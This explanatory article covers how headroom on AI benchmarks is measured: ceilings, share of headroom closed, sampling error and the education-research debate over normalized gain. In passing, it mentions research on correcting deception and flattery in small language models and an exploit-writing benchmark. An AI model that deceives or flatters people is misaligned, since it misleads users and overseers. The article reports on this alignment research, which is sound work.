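# Measuring how far AI benchmark scores are from a human-level ceiling

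## What headroom is and why people measure it

Headroom is the distance between an AI system's score on a benchmark and the score that counts as complete. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, one of the best known, has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. A system that answers 178 of them correctly scores about 90%, which leaves about 10% as headroom if a perfect score counts as complete. A headroom metric measures this remaining distance, or how much of it a new system has removed.

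Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Blind guessing earns about 25%, the random baseline that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives for tests of this kind. This is the floor, the score that counts as zero progress. The ceiling is the score that counts as complete, here 100%. A system that scores 80% has 20 points of headroom. If its successor scores 90%, the share of headroom closed is the 10-point gain divided by the original 20-point headroom, or one half. Education researchers use the same ratio for classes of students and call it normalized gain.

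The floor cancels out of that last calculation, but it matters a lot when interpreting a score. Measured from the 25% guessing rate, the system at 80% has covered 55 of the 75 points between floor and ceiling, or 73%. Some floors are far higher. *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*, a blog post on comparing classifiers, describes two hypothetical programs with 98% and 99% accuracy. Both are excellent if a trivial method reaches only 50%. But a trivial method can reach 97.5% when nearly every item belongs to the same category, and the 98% program then makes only a fifth fewer errors than that method.

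### Why percentage points mislead near the top

People usually measure headroom because gains near the top of a test look small in percentage points, even when they halve the errors. The same blog post compares a fall in the error rate from 4% to 2% with a fall from 80% to 78%. The first halves the mistakes that users run into, while the second removes one in forty. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading how independently AI systems can operate, treats a gain of 0.05 from a score of 0.90 as different in kind from the same gain at 0.50. The gain at 0.90 closes half of the remaining headroom, and the gain at 0.50 closes a tenth.

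Current models illustrate the difference. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's scores beside those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores, with full marks as the ceiling.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer work through a command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 33% |
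| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 86% |
| ExploitGym (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 26% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | 40% |

A single point on ARC-AGI-1 closes a larger share of headroom than twenty points on Terminal-Bench, but the ratio alone cannot show which is the greater achievement. *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* points out that going from 40% errors to 20% and going from 2% to 1% both halve the error rate, yet users would notice the first far more. Readers therefore need the raw scores as well as the ratio. The ratio is also unstable when headroom is small. The 1.4-point gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to about three questions out of 198, but it closes a quarter of the headroom that was left.

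### Who uses the measure

Developers use headroom to compare their own models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that responses containing errors were 30% less common, in relative terms, than with the previous model. Since the errors are the headroom, this means the new model closed 30% of it. OpenAI added that other models had detected the errors and might have made mistakes.

Researchers also use this kind of score for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents invent training methods to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. They scored each method by "safety headroom closed", where 0 is the untreated model's score and 1 is a perfect benchmark score. A method that makes the model worse gets a negative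 number. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because picking the best of roughly 150 scored methods inflates the agents' result.

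*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale for 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each agent starts with a working but mediocre solution. The leaderboard sets that solution at 0% and an estimate of the best achievable result at 100%. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, averages 54.6%, which leaves 45.4 points of headroom.

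Commentators also use headroom to judge how close AI is to human level, usually measuring the gap to a human score instead of a perfect one. In a typical example, R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a news report on Stanford University's annual survey of the field, compared the best model's 50.1% on a test of reading analog clocks with 90.1% for people, a gap of 40 points.

Technical papers also use "headroom" to mean how much a system's score would rise if someone with the answer key picked the best of its many attempts at each task. *RTSM* (2026), on classifying time series, and *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), on controlling robots, use the word this way. Both kinds of headroom can be calculated for Claude Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench. Its score of 54.6% is 45.4 points below the ceilings, and taking its best attempt out of eight on each task would raise the score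 to 68.3%, a gain of 13.7 points. Such a gain can make a system look more capable than it is. *Oracle headroom without signal* (2026), on estimating heart rates from thermal images, shows that a large enough pool of random guesses will contain one near the right answer, so the gain can appear even when the system's attempts contain no information about the answer. From here on, headroom means the distance to a ceiling.

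### Three ceilings

People measure that distance to at least three different ceilings and often do not state which.

Full marks is the simplest: every task right, 100%. It needs no extra research, which is why most headline figures assume it.

The attainable ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get, given any wrong answer keys and broken tasks in the test. If the answer key for a question is wrong, a system that gives the correct answer loses the mark. Nobody can determine this ceiling from the test alone. *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* calls upper bounds of this kind incredibly difficult to compute, mainly because the people who label the data must choose a single answer even for unclear cases.

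The human reference is a human result that an evaluator adopts as the ceiling. It depends on who took the test, under what conditions, and how the evaluator combined their results. A system can score above the human reference. It can also score above the attainable ceiling by matching errors in the answer key, but it can't score above full marks.

On a hypothetical test of 200 questions, a model gets 176 right, or 88%. Twelve questions have wrong answer keys, so a perfect system would score 188, or 94%. A group of specialists averaged 180, or 90%. The model is therefore 12 percentage points from full marks, 6 from the attainable ceiling and 2 from the human reference. A successor that scores 182, or 91%, closes a quarter of the headroom to full marks and half of the headroom to the attainable ceiling, and it beats the specialists' average. A company could truthfully report any of these results,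 and they would give readers very different impressions.

Real benchmarks produce the same spread. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists scores of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, about 65% for people with doctorates in the relevant field, and 34% for skilled non-experts, even with web access. The model is 3.7 points short of full marks and about 31 points above the experts. According to R&D World, the Stanford survey uses an expert score of 81.2% for GPQA, which would reduce the model's lead to about 15 points.

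Not every ceiling fits neatly into one of the three types. Cole and colleagues say that the ceilings in OWE-Bench differ in kind. Six are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set. Six are engineering limits that the task authors estimated, four add a margin to the best result anyone has achieved, eight come from a model of what is attainable or a reference solution, and two are targets the authors chose. Some may be out of reach and others may be beatable, so an average of 54.6% across all 26 tasks is only a rough measure of how much room remains. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests language models on games with hidden information, and its ceiling is an ideal player that reasons by the rules of probability. One model scores −0.68 on one property because it falls far below the floor.

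*The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models for mathematical constructions and uses a proven mathematical bound as the ceiling. On 30 of the 64 problems where such a bound exists, the best result people have published counts as zero, so a model that matches it earns nothing, though it would earn 100% on a scale with a human ceiling. Readers need to know where the human result lies on the scale before they can compare a score like "40% of the gap closed" with human performance.

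For the same reason, reaching a human reference is different from saturating a test. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies how AI evaluation works, considers a test saturated when the best systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approach the highest level the test allows in practice. It calls a test stagnant when scores cluster well below that level and a new technique may still raise them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated but notes that optimization problems behave differently. For example, a test of how much a system can speed up a numerical program can still distinguish between systems that have beaten any human result.

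### Distance left on a test and distance to human ability

Once an evaluator has set a ceiling for a test, subtracting an AI's score from it gives the headroom left on that test. The difference shows how far the AI is from human ability only if the test's tasks represent that ability and equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in ability. Most arguments about headroom are about whether those conditions hold.

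In the forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that most benchmarks can rank systems loosely but cannot show what fraction of the way a system is to human-level AI. For example, a model that solves 150 of the 300 problems in the original FrontierMath scores 50%, but Lizka thinks it would be silly to conclude that the model is halfway to automating mathematics. The same sudden 20-point rise might reflect a real advance in mathematical skill or a single new technique that unlocked 60 similar problems.

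A large gap is as unreliable a guide as a small one. Cole and colleagues, who built OWE-Bench, rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two thirds of the way to the ceiling, and kept 26 of the roughly 400 that had passed their automated checks. They acknowledge that low scores on the benchmark therefore partly reflect how they chose the tasks, and they warn that their percentages are not percentages of human capability.

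How close AI appears to be to human experts also depends on the test. In the Stanford survey, models had passed the expert score on GPQA. R&D World reports that on PaperArena, a test of research work with scientific papers, the best system reached 38.8%, less than half the 83.5% scored by experts with doctorates.

A shrinking gap still has some value as evidence. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, said on its podcast that models with high GPQA scores also do well on similar questions. The dispute is over how far the skill extends beyond those. When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The comparison was based on how many actions a solver needs, and the model needed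 fewer than the human figure on 96% of levels. Kamradt also called the result a meaningful step change in how models handle new environments, which is a claim about ability and needs more support than the score.

Burnham's later *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) opens with "Can AI do my job?" He notes that most existing benchmarks pose narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report. In Epoch's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

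## How the share of headroom closed is calculated

The calculation needs a ceiling, c, and a score, s, both on the same scale. Headroom is c − s. To compare an older system with a newer one, let s₁ be the older score and s₂ the newer one. The share of headroom closed, g, is then

g = (s₂ − s₁) / (c − s₁)

The share of headroom closed equals 0 if the score has not changed and 1 if the new system reaches the ceiling. It is negative if the new system is worse.

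If the ceiling is full marks, then c = 1 and the headroom is the error rate, e. The formula becomes (e₁ − e₂) / e₁, which is the relative error reduction.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in a study of AI agents that try to improve another AI model. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 raised the model's score from 17.67% to 50.33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 51.33% to 83.33% on GPQA Diamond. The gains are almost the same size, 32.7 and 32.0 points, but the agent closed 40% of the headroom on the first test and 66% on the second, because GPQA Diamond had much less headroom to begin with. The agents had access to the test tasks while they worked, so neither figure measures how the improved model would do on new tasks.

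Dividing by headroom is fair if methods tend to fix a similar share of errors wherever they start, and there is a little evidence that some do. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a way of giving hints to models that answer questions about images, across 17 model-benchmark pairings. The four pairings that started at 85% accuracy or higher gained about 1 point on average, and the other 13 gained about 6. The correlation between starting accuracy and gain was −0.60. When each gain is divided by the starting error rate, the correlation shrinks to −0.19, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few pairings.

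That is one method on 17 pairings, and other methods may behave differently. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), on models that learn from their own output, includes a useful check on whether training helped a model's weak skill in particular. It compares the share of headroom closed on that skill with the shares closed on an easy skill and on a different skill that started about as low. The study attributes a special effect on the weak skill to the training only if that skill's share is larger than both of the others.

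### The same ratio under other names

The share closed compares two systems. To place a single system between a floor, f, and a ceiling, evaluators use

n = (s − f) / (c − f)

The formula is the same, with the floor in place of the older score. On a two-option test with equal numbers of each answer, guessing earns 50%, so *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) recommends 50% as the floor. A system that scores 75% is then halfway from the floor to full marks.

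The remaining distance to the ceiling is 1 − n, which equals (c − s) / (c − f). Dividing the newer system's remaining distance by the older system's cancels c − f, so the choice of floor does not affect the share of headroom closed.

Several fields use this ratio with their own choices of floor and ceiling.

| Measure | What counts as 0 | What counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-normalized score, for AI that plays video games | A player that moves at random | A human player |
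| Closed fraction, for agents that improve AI models | The model before the agent's changes | Full marks |
| Performance gap recovered, for AI models trained by weaker ones | The weaker model | The stronger model trained on correct answers |
| Skill score, for weather forecasts | A reference forecast, such as the long-run average | A perfect forecast |
| Cohen's kappa, for agreement between two raters | The agreement expected by chance | Complete agreement |

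Cole and colleagues point out that their OWE-Bench scores follow the same formula as human-normalized scores on Atari games. Chen and colleagues call the closed fraction "safety headroom closed."

Burns and colleagues introduced a measure called performance gap recovered in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, they used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. The small model labels the training data, and a large model learns from those labels. Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same large model trained on correct labels scores 90%. The large model has then recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or half of the gap. In the experiments, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tests, but usually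 only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

The ceiling in that study is another model's score, so 100% does not mean perfect or human-level. The same is true of *RSI Arena* (2026), where 0 is the score of an untuned base model and 100 is the score of a finished model from NVIDIA.

Weather forecasters usually calculate a skill score from errors. If the reference forecast has an average error of 0.20 and a new forecast has 0.15, the skill score is 1 − 0.15/0.20, or 25%. This is the relative error reduction, with the reference forecast as the older system.

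Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, shows how much the floor can matter. If two graders agree on 90% of essays and each passes half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 40/50, or 0.80. If they agree just as often but each passes 90% of the essays, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 8/18, or 0.44.

Some measures resemble the share of headroom closed but are calculated differently. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a "normalized test improvement" for agents that do machine-learning research. This measure divides the gain by the whole range from the worst possible result to the best, so a rise in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.05, whereas the share of headroom closed would be 0.50. The best of the six existing agents in the comparison averages 0.193, which does not mean that the agent closed a fifth of the headroom.

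*ResearchGym* (2026), another test of research agents, divides the agent's score by the best published score without subtracting a floor. Many of the results are above 0.9 even though the agent did worse than a simpler method it was given at the start. For example, if the simpler method scores 58, the best published method 60 and the agent 56, the agent gets 56/60, or 0.93. With the simpler method as the floor, it would get (56 − 58)/(60 − 58), or −1.

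*The Endless Exam* keeps both anchors, the best known result and the proven limit, but takes logarithms before calculating the share. If the best known construction has size 100, the proven limit is 400 and a model finds a construction of size 200, the ordinary ratio is 100/300, or 33%. With logarithms it is 50%, because going from 100 to 200 is one of the two doublings between 100 and 400.

All of these ratios become erratic when the floor and ceiling are close together. If they are half a point apart, a gain of two points counts as 400%. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, therefore limits each task's score to between −1 and 1. Cole and colleagues limit theirs to between 0 and 1, so an agent that makes a solution worse gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged.

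The ratio is meaningless if the floor is above the ceiling, which can happen when the ceiling is another model's score. For example, if a weak supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling model 68% and the student 69%, the formula gives +50% even though the student did worse than its supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats performance gap recovered as invalid in such cases.

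### Why successive gains multiply

If three generations of a system score 60%, 80% and 90% and the ceiling is 100%, headroom falls from 40 points to 20 to 10. Each new generation closes half of the remaining headroom. Together, the two steps close 30 of the original 40 points, which is 75%, not the 100% that adding the two halves would give.

The shares that remain are what combine neatly. After one step, the remaining share is

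1 − g = (c − s₂) / (c − s₁)

The next step leaves (c − s₃) / (c − s₂) of the headroom that remained before it. Multiplying this by the first step's remaining share, (c − s₂) / (c − s₁), cancels c − s₂ and gives (c − s₃) / (c − s₁), the share remaining after both steps. In the example, each step leaves half the headroom, so a quarter remains after both. The same works for any number of steps. Five releases that each close 20% of the remaining headroom leave 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original headroom, so together they close about 67%.

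Successive drops in the logarithm of headroom can be added together, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, each unit is one halving of the headroom, so a rise from 60% to 80% is one halving, a rise from 80% to 90% is another, and the total is two. Halvings also treat gains and losses symmetrically. A system that rises from 80% to 90% closes 50% of its headroom, but falling back to 80% counts as closing −100%. In halvings, the two moves are +1 and −1. A system at the ceiling has no defined position on this scale, because the logarithm of zero does not exist.

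The multiplication rule holds for any ceiling, but the shares change with the ceiling. With the ceiling at 95%, the headroom of the same three systems is 35, 15 and 5 points. The first step closes 57% and the second 67%, and together they close 86%. Progress that looked steady under the first ceiling now appears to speed up, although the scores are the same.

### How much an error in the ceiling matters

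Calculus gives the size of this effect. Differentiating g with respect to the ceiling gives

dg/dc = −(s₂ − s₁) / (c − s₁)² = −g / (c − s₁)

The minus sign means that a higher ceiling lowers g for the same gain. The headroom in the denominator means that this effect grows as the older score approaches the ceiling. Moving the ceiling by one point changes g by about a fortieth of its value when the headroom is 40 points, and by about a fifth when it is 5 points.

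A rise from 80% to 85% closes 25% of the headroom if the ceiling is 100%, 33% if it is 95% and 50% if it is 90%. The headroom left is then 15, 10 or 5 points, respectively. Someone who sets the ceiling too high will therefore underestimate the share of headroom the last model closed and overestimate how much is left.

Estimates of the ceiling for a single dataset can differ widely. GoEmotions is a dataset of online comments that people have labelled with emotions, and the labellers often disagree. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compares several systems on it, and the best gets 38.2% of the comments wrong. By a conservative estimate, about 39% of those errors are unavoidable, which puts the ceiling near 85% accuracy and leaves the best system about 23 points of headroom. By a second estimate, all of the errors are unavoidable, so the ceiling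 is near 62% and the system has no headroom.

A single score n, measured from a fixed floor f to a ceiling c, is less sensitive to errors in these endpoints. Each point added to the ceiling changes n by about −n / (c − f), and each point added to the floor changes it by about −(1 − n) / (c − f). On a four-option test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 92.5% gives n = 0.90. Moving the ceiling by a point shifts n by 1.2 percentage points, while moving the floor by a point shifts it by 0.13. For a system near the floor, an error in the floor has the larger effect.

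*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses both anchors to evaluate probes, which are simple models that researchers train to read information out of a larger model's internal activity. In scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in cells, probes with similar raw scores recovered 28% to 57% of the headroom, depending on the dataset. The study could not estimate a ceiling for published probes of language models, so it used 1. If the true ceilings are lower, those probes recovered a larger share than the study reports.

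### Sampling error near the ceiling

Even when the ceiling is known exactly, the score s is an estimate from a limited number of questions. A standard approach, used for example in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024), is to assume that a system has a fixed chance of getting each question right. With N questions, the standard error of s is then √(s(1 − s)/N), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of s.

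For a score of 95% on 500 questions, the interval is about ±1.9 points, which is 38% of the 5 points of headroom. For a score of 60% on the same 500 questions, the interval is wider, at ±4.3 points, but this is only 11% of the 40 points of headroom. As scores rise, the interval narrows but becomes a larger share of the headroom.

Near the ceiling, the relative uncertainty in the headroom is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of wrong answers. A system that scores 95% on 500 questions has made 25 errors, so the uncertainty is about 1.96/5, or 39%. Measuring its headroom to within 10% of its value would take about 7,300 questions. The symmetrical interval is also slightly inaccurate this close to 100%. The Wilson interval, a common correction, runs from 92.7% to 96.6%, so the headroom could be between 3.4 and 7.3 points.

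Comparing two systems is harder still. Suppose a successor scores 96% on the same test, making 20 errors instead of 25 and closing 20% of the headroom. If the two systems' results were independent, the uncertainty in the one-point gain would be ±2.6 points. Even if the starting headroom were known exactly, the share closed could be from −31% to 71%.

Systems tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores are correlated and the difference between them is less uncertain. Longjohn and colleagues show that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the standard deviation of the difference to about 70% of its value for independent scores. In the example, this would narrow the range for the share closed to between −16% and 56%, which still includes zero.

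### Errors fixed and errors added

Giving two systems the same tasks also reveals which results changed. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, make use of this in a study of coding agents. They automatically revise an agent's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and steers it through a task, and leave the model alone. Let p₀ be the original success rate, r the share of earlier failures that the new harness turns into successes, and q the share of earlier successes that it turns into failures. The change in score is

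(1 − p₀)r − p₀q

Dividing by the headroom, 1 − p₀, gives the share of headroom closed: r − q·p₀/(1 − p₀).

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of coding tasks, the original harness solved 73.2% of the tasks. The revised harness gained 13.0 points by solving tasks the original had failed and lost 9.7 points by failing tasks the original had solved, for a net gain of 3.2 points (the figures are rounded). It therefore fixed about 49% of the failures but closed only 12% of the headroom. A rival method gained 12.7 points from earlier failures but lost 16.8, so it finished below its starting score. Some of these gains and losses would probably appear between two runs of an unchanged agent, because agents' behavior varies.

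The formula also shows why strong systems are hard to improve. For a system that scores 73.2%, a change that fixes half of the failures leaves the score unchanged if it also spoils about 18% of the earlier successes. At 95%, spoiling 2.6% is enough to cancel the improvement.

### Points, errors and odds

A gain can also be expressed as a change in odds. The odds for a score s are s/(1 − s), the number of successes for each failure. Scores of 80% and 90% give odds of 4 and 9, so the odds ratio between them is 2.25. The table compares three ways of describing the same gains, with full marks as the ceiling.

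| Scores | Gain in points | Relative error reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1% | 2.02 |
| 20% to 60% | 40 | 50% | 6.00 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 1.50 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 2.02 |

The odds ratio equals s₂/s₁ multiplied by 1/(1 − g). Near the ceiling s₂/s₁ is almost 1, so the odds ratio depends almost entirely on the relative error reduction. The two measures differ more at low scores. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the successes but removes only about 1% of the errors, and it has the same odds ratio as going from 98% to 99%. This symmetry is one reason statisticians like odds, and they also use the logarithm of the odds as a scale of ability.

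One drawback of odds is that few readers know intuitively what an odds ratio of 2.25 means. Another is that the ratio depends on the floor, unlike the share of headroom closed. With a floor of f, the odds become (s − f)/(c − s), so a floor of 25% raises the ratio for the move from 80% to 90% to 2.36.

The second and last rows of the table show how large the difference that *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* warns about can be. Both rows count as a 50% error reduction, but going from 20% to 60% prevents 400 failures per thousand requests, while going from 98% to 99% prevents 10. The odds ratios also differ, at 6.00 and 2.02, but by much less than the fortyfold difference users would see.

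How much users would notice the second improvement depends on what they use the system for. Someone who asks single questions will see one fewer wrong answer in a hundred. But if a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and mistakes are independent, a system that gets 98% of steps right will finish the job about 13% of the time, and one that gets 99% right about 37% of the time. Going from 20% to 60% per step would make no practical difference to that job, because the system would almost always fail either way.

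## What education research found about normalized gain

Dividing a gain by the headroom is justified only if it makes gains from different starting scores comparable. Education researchers, who used this ratio long before AI developers did, have used data from thousands of students to test whether it does, but they still disagree.

The ratio solves a problem with raw gains. Students who do well on a test before a course (the pretest) have fewer questions left to get right on the test afterwards (the post-test), and those questions tend to be the hardest. Carl Hovland and colleagues used the ratio in 1949 to measure how much instructional films taught, according to *Course assessment using multi-stage pre/post testing and the components of normalized change* (Dellwo, 2010). Frank Gery proposed it in 1972 as a "gap-closing measure" for research on teaching economics, according to *Theoretical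 comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (Bao, 2006). The physicist Richard Hake later arrived at it independently and made it standard in his field. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Normalized Gain* (2003), Hake guessed that before 1998 probably fewer than 100 people in the world had known how much better the ratio was than the raw gain.

### Hake's survey of physics courses

Hake's 1998 survey, *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, covered 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students at high schools, colleges and universities. Students took a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, either the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor, at the start and end of the course. Hake calculated each course's normalized gain from its class averages, with full marks as the ceiling.

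Fourteen courses were traditional, relying on lectures, recipe-style lab work and exams with routine problems. They closed 23% of the headroom on average, and none reached 30%. In the other 48 courses, students worked through problems actively and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers. Those courses closed 48% on average, though seven closed less than 30% and none reached 70%.

Average pretest scores in the 62 courses ranged from 18% to 71%. Raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the pretest score, so classes that started high tended to gain fewer points. The post-test score had a correlation of +0.55 with the pretest score. Normalized gain had almost no correlation with the pretest score (+0.02), and Hake concluded that the measure allowed fair comparisons between very different groups of students.

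At his average for traditional courses, a class that starts at 30% would close 23% of its headroom and end at about 46%. At his average for interactive courses, a class that starts at 60% would close 48% and end at about 79%. The raw gains of 16 and 19 points make the two courses look almost equally effective, but the second has more than twice the normalized gain. Ranking them by normalized gain is fair only if a course of a given quality closes about the same share of headroom wherever its students start. If the share tends to rise with the pretest score, a school that enrolls well-prepared students will appear to teach better than it does.

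One correlation near zero is modest evidence for such a strong condition. With 62 courses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to +0.27, so the survey could have missed a weak relationship. Hake also asked for data at talks and on mailing lists, and acknowledged that this favored outstanding courses. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016) add in *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, that only about half of the gains were calculated from students who had taken both tests. In the rest, weak students dropping out before the post-test could raise the class average even if nobody learned anything.

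The evidence that interactive teaching works better is stronger. Hake compared interactive and traditional courses within the same institution in six cases, and the interactive courses closed 23 to 33 percentage points more of the headroom.

### Whether the starting score still matters

Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, looked only at interactive courses, which removes the largest difference in teaching method. Across 38 classes with 2,948 students, those with higher pretest scores had higher normalized gains. The same pattern held among individual students at three of the four universities they examined. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, cite the correlation from this work as 0.33, so pretest scores account for about 11% of the variation in gains.

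Coletta and Phillips also gave 65 students a test of scientific reasoning. The students' reasoning scores predicted their normalized gains better than their pretest scores did.

Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, went further and described normalized gain as biased in favor of groups with high pretest scores. They used data from 4,551 students in 89 courses in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, and compared normalized gain with Cohen's d, a measure that is common in other fields:

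d = (average post-test score − average pretest score) / pooled standard deviation

The effect size d is the gain divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of students' scores on the two tests. Suppose one class rises from 40% to 55% and another from 70% to 85%, and the standard deviation is 15 points on every test. Both classes have a d of 1, but their normalized gains are 25% and 50%.

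The choice of measure affects conclusions about fairness between groups. If men start a course with higher scores than women and both gain the same number of points, the men will appear to have learned more when measured by normalized gain. According to Christman and colleagues, Nissen and colleagues argued that normalized gain therefore overstates such inequalities.

Coletta and Steinert defended normalized gain in a 2020 reply. They argued that Nissen and colleagues had left out students' reasoning ability, which affects both the pretest score and the gain. They presented five examples, including one that Nissen and colleagues had cited, and found no bias in any of them.

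This could happen in a class where half the students are strong reasoners who start between 40% and 60% on the pretest and close 60% of their headroom, while the other half are weaker reasoners who start between 20% and 40% and close 30%. Within each half, the starting score has no effect on the share closed, but across the whole class, students with higher pretest scores close more of their headroom.

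Earlier results make this explanation plausible. Coletta, Phillips and Steinert reported in 2007 that normalized gain on the Force Concept Inventory correlated with scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The correlation was 0.57 among 335 high school students and 0.46 among 292 university students.

Both sides accept that well-prepared students can have higher normalized gains, but they disagree about whether the formula produces the difference or those students really learn a larger share of what they don't know. Pretest and post-test scores alone cannot settle this, because both explanations predict the same pattern. A measure on which strong students do better may be acceptable for finding out how much of the remaining material students learned, but not for judging the teacher, unless the comparison also allows for the students' ability. Coletta and Steinert recommend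 considering SAT or reasoning scores alongside normalized gain, and say that ability may affect a class's gain more than the teaching method does.

Later studies disagree about whether normalized gain depends on students' preparation. McKagan and colleagues mention a 2016 analysis of published results that found no correlation between pretest scores and normalized gain. Christman and colleagues studied 4,409 students who took the same mechanics course at one American university over nine years. Students who were ready for calculus when they arrived usually took the course in spring, so the spring classes had higher mathematics and pretest scores than the autumn ones. The spring classes also had higher normalized gains and a higher Cohen's d, so neither measure removed the effect of preparation.

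Christman and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with a curve showing the average post-test score at each pretest score. An instructor could then estimate how a course would perform with better or worse prepared students. In their example, converting the results to a better-prepared student population dramatically changed how well the course appeared to work.

### The average of the gains and the gain of the averages

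Researchers can calculate a class's normalized gain in two ways, and the results usually differ. Hake (2006), in *Two Ways to Calculate the Normalized Gain for a Course*, gives the example of a class of two students. One rises from 75% to 95%, closing 80% of her gap to a perfect score, and the other rises from 0% to 50%, closing 50%. Averaging their individual gains gives 65%. Hake's own method averages the scores first and gives 56%, because together the students gained 70 of a possible 125 points.

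The second method gives more weight to students with more headroom. If hᵢ is a student's headroom and gᵢ the share of it that the student closed, the gain of the averages is

(h₁g₁ + h₂g₂ + …) / (h₁ + h₂ + …)

In Hake's example the weaker student has 100 points of headroom and the stronger one 25, so the weaker student counts four times as much in the gain of the averages. The gain of the averages equals the average of the individual gains if the share of headroom that students close is uncorrelated with how much headroom they have. The average of the individual gains is higher if students who start high close larger shares, and lower if they close smaller shares.

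Researchers can calculate a class's normalized gain by averaging the students' individual gains or by using the class's average scores. Hake thought the choice rarely mattered, because the two results were usually within 5% of each other in classes of more than 20 students. But Bao found a larger difference in a class of 105 at Ohio State University, where the average of the individual gains was 36.4% and the gain from the class averages was 43.5%. Many students in that class with middling or high pretest scores had not improved or had done worse. In Bao's simulations of 100-student classes with a 20-point average gain, the average of the individual gains ranged from 22% below the gain from the class averages to 19% above it, depending on which students improved most. According to McKagan and colleagues, most studies do not specify which method was used, and some researchers publish one formula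 but use the other.

Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, analyzed how random error in test scores affects two ways of calculating normalized gain, from the average scores or by averaging each student's gain. In their model, each student closes some share of the headroom, and this share is unrelated to what the student knew at the start. Without random error, both methods recover the true average share. With it, the first method is still unbiased, but the second is not.

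Luck on the pretest can bias an average of individual normalized gains. A student whose true scores are 50% on the pretest and 75% on the posttest has a normalized gain of 50%. If good luck raises the pretest score to 60%, the calculated gain is 15/40, or 37.5%. If bad luck lowers it to 40%, the gain is 35/60, or 58.3%. The average of these two gains is 47.9%, even though the errors are the same size. Averaging the two pretest scores before calculating the gain gives the correct 50%.

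The same luck also creates a false negative correlation between pretest scores and gains, since the lucky student in the example has a high pretest score and a low gain. Navarrete and colleagues use this to defend normalized gain, arguing that a correlation with the pretest need not mean that the measure is biased. But this kind of error cannot explain the positive correlations that Coletta and Phillips and Nissen and colleagues reported. The model also assumes that starting knowledge does not affect the share of the remaining gap that a student closes, which is the point in dispute. More usefully, it shows that averaging scores before dividing protects the estimate from random error.

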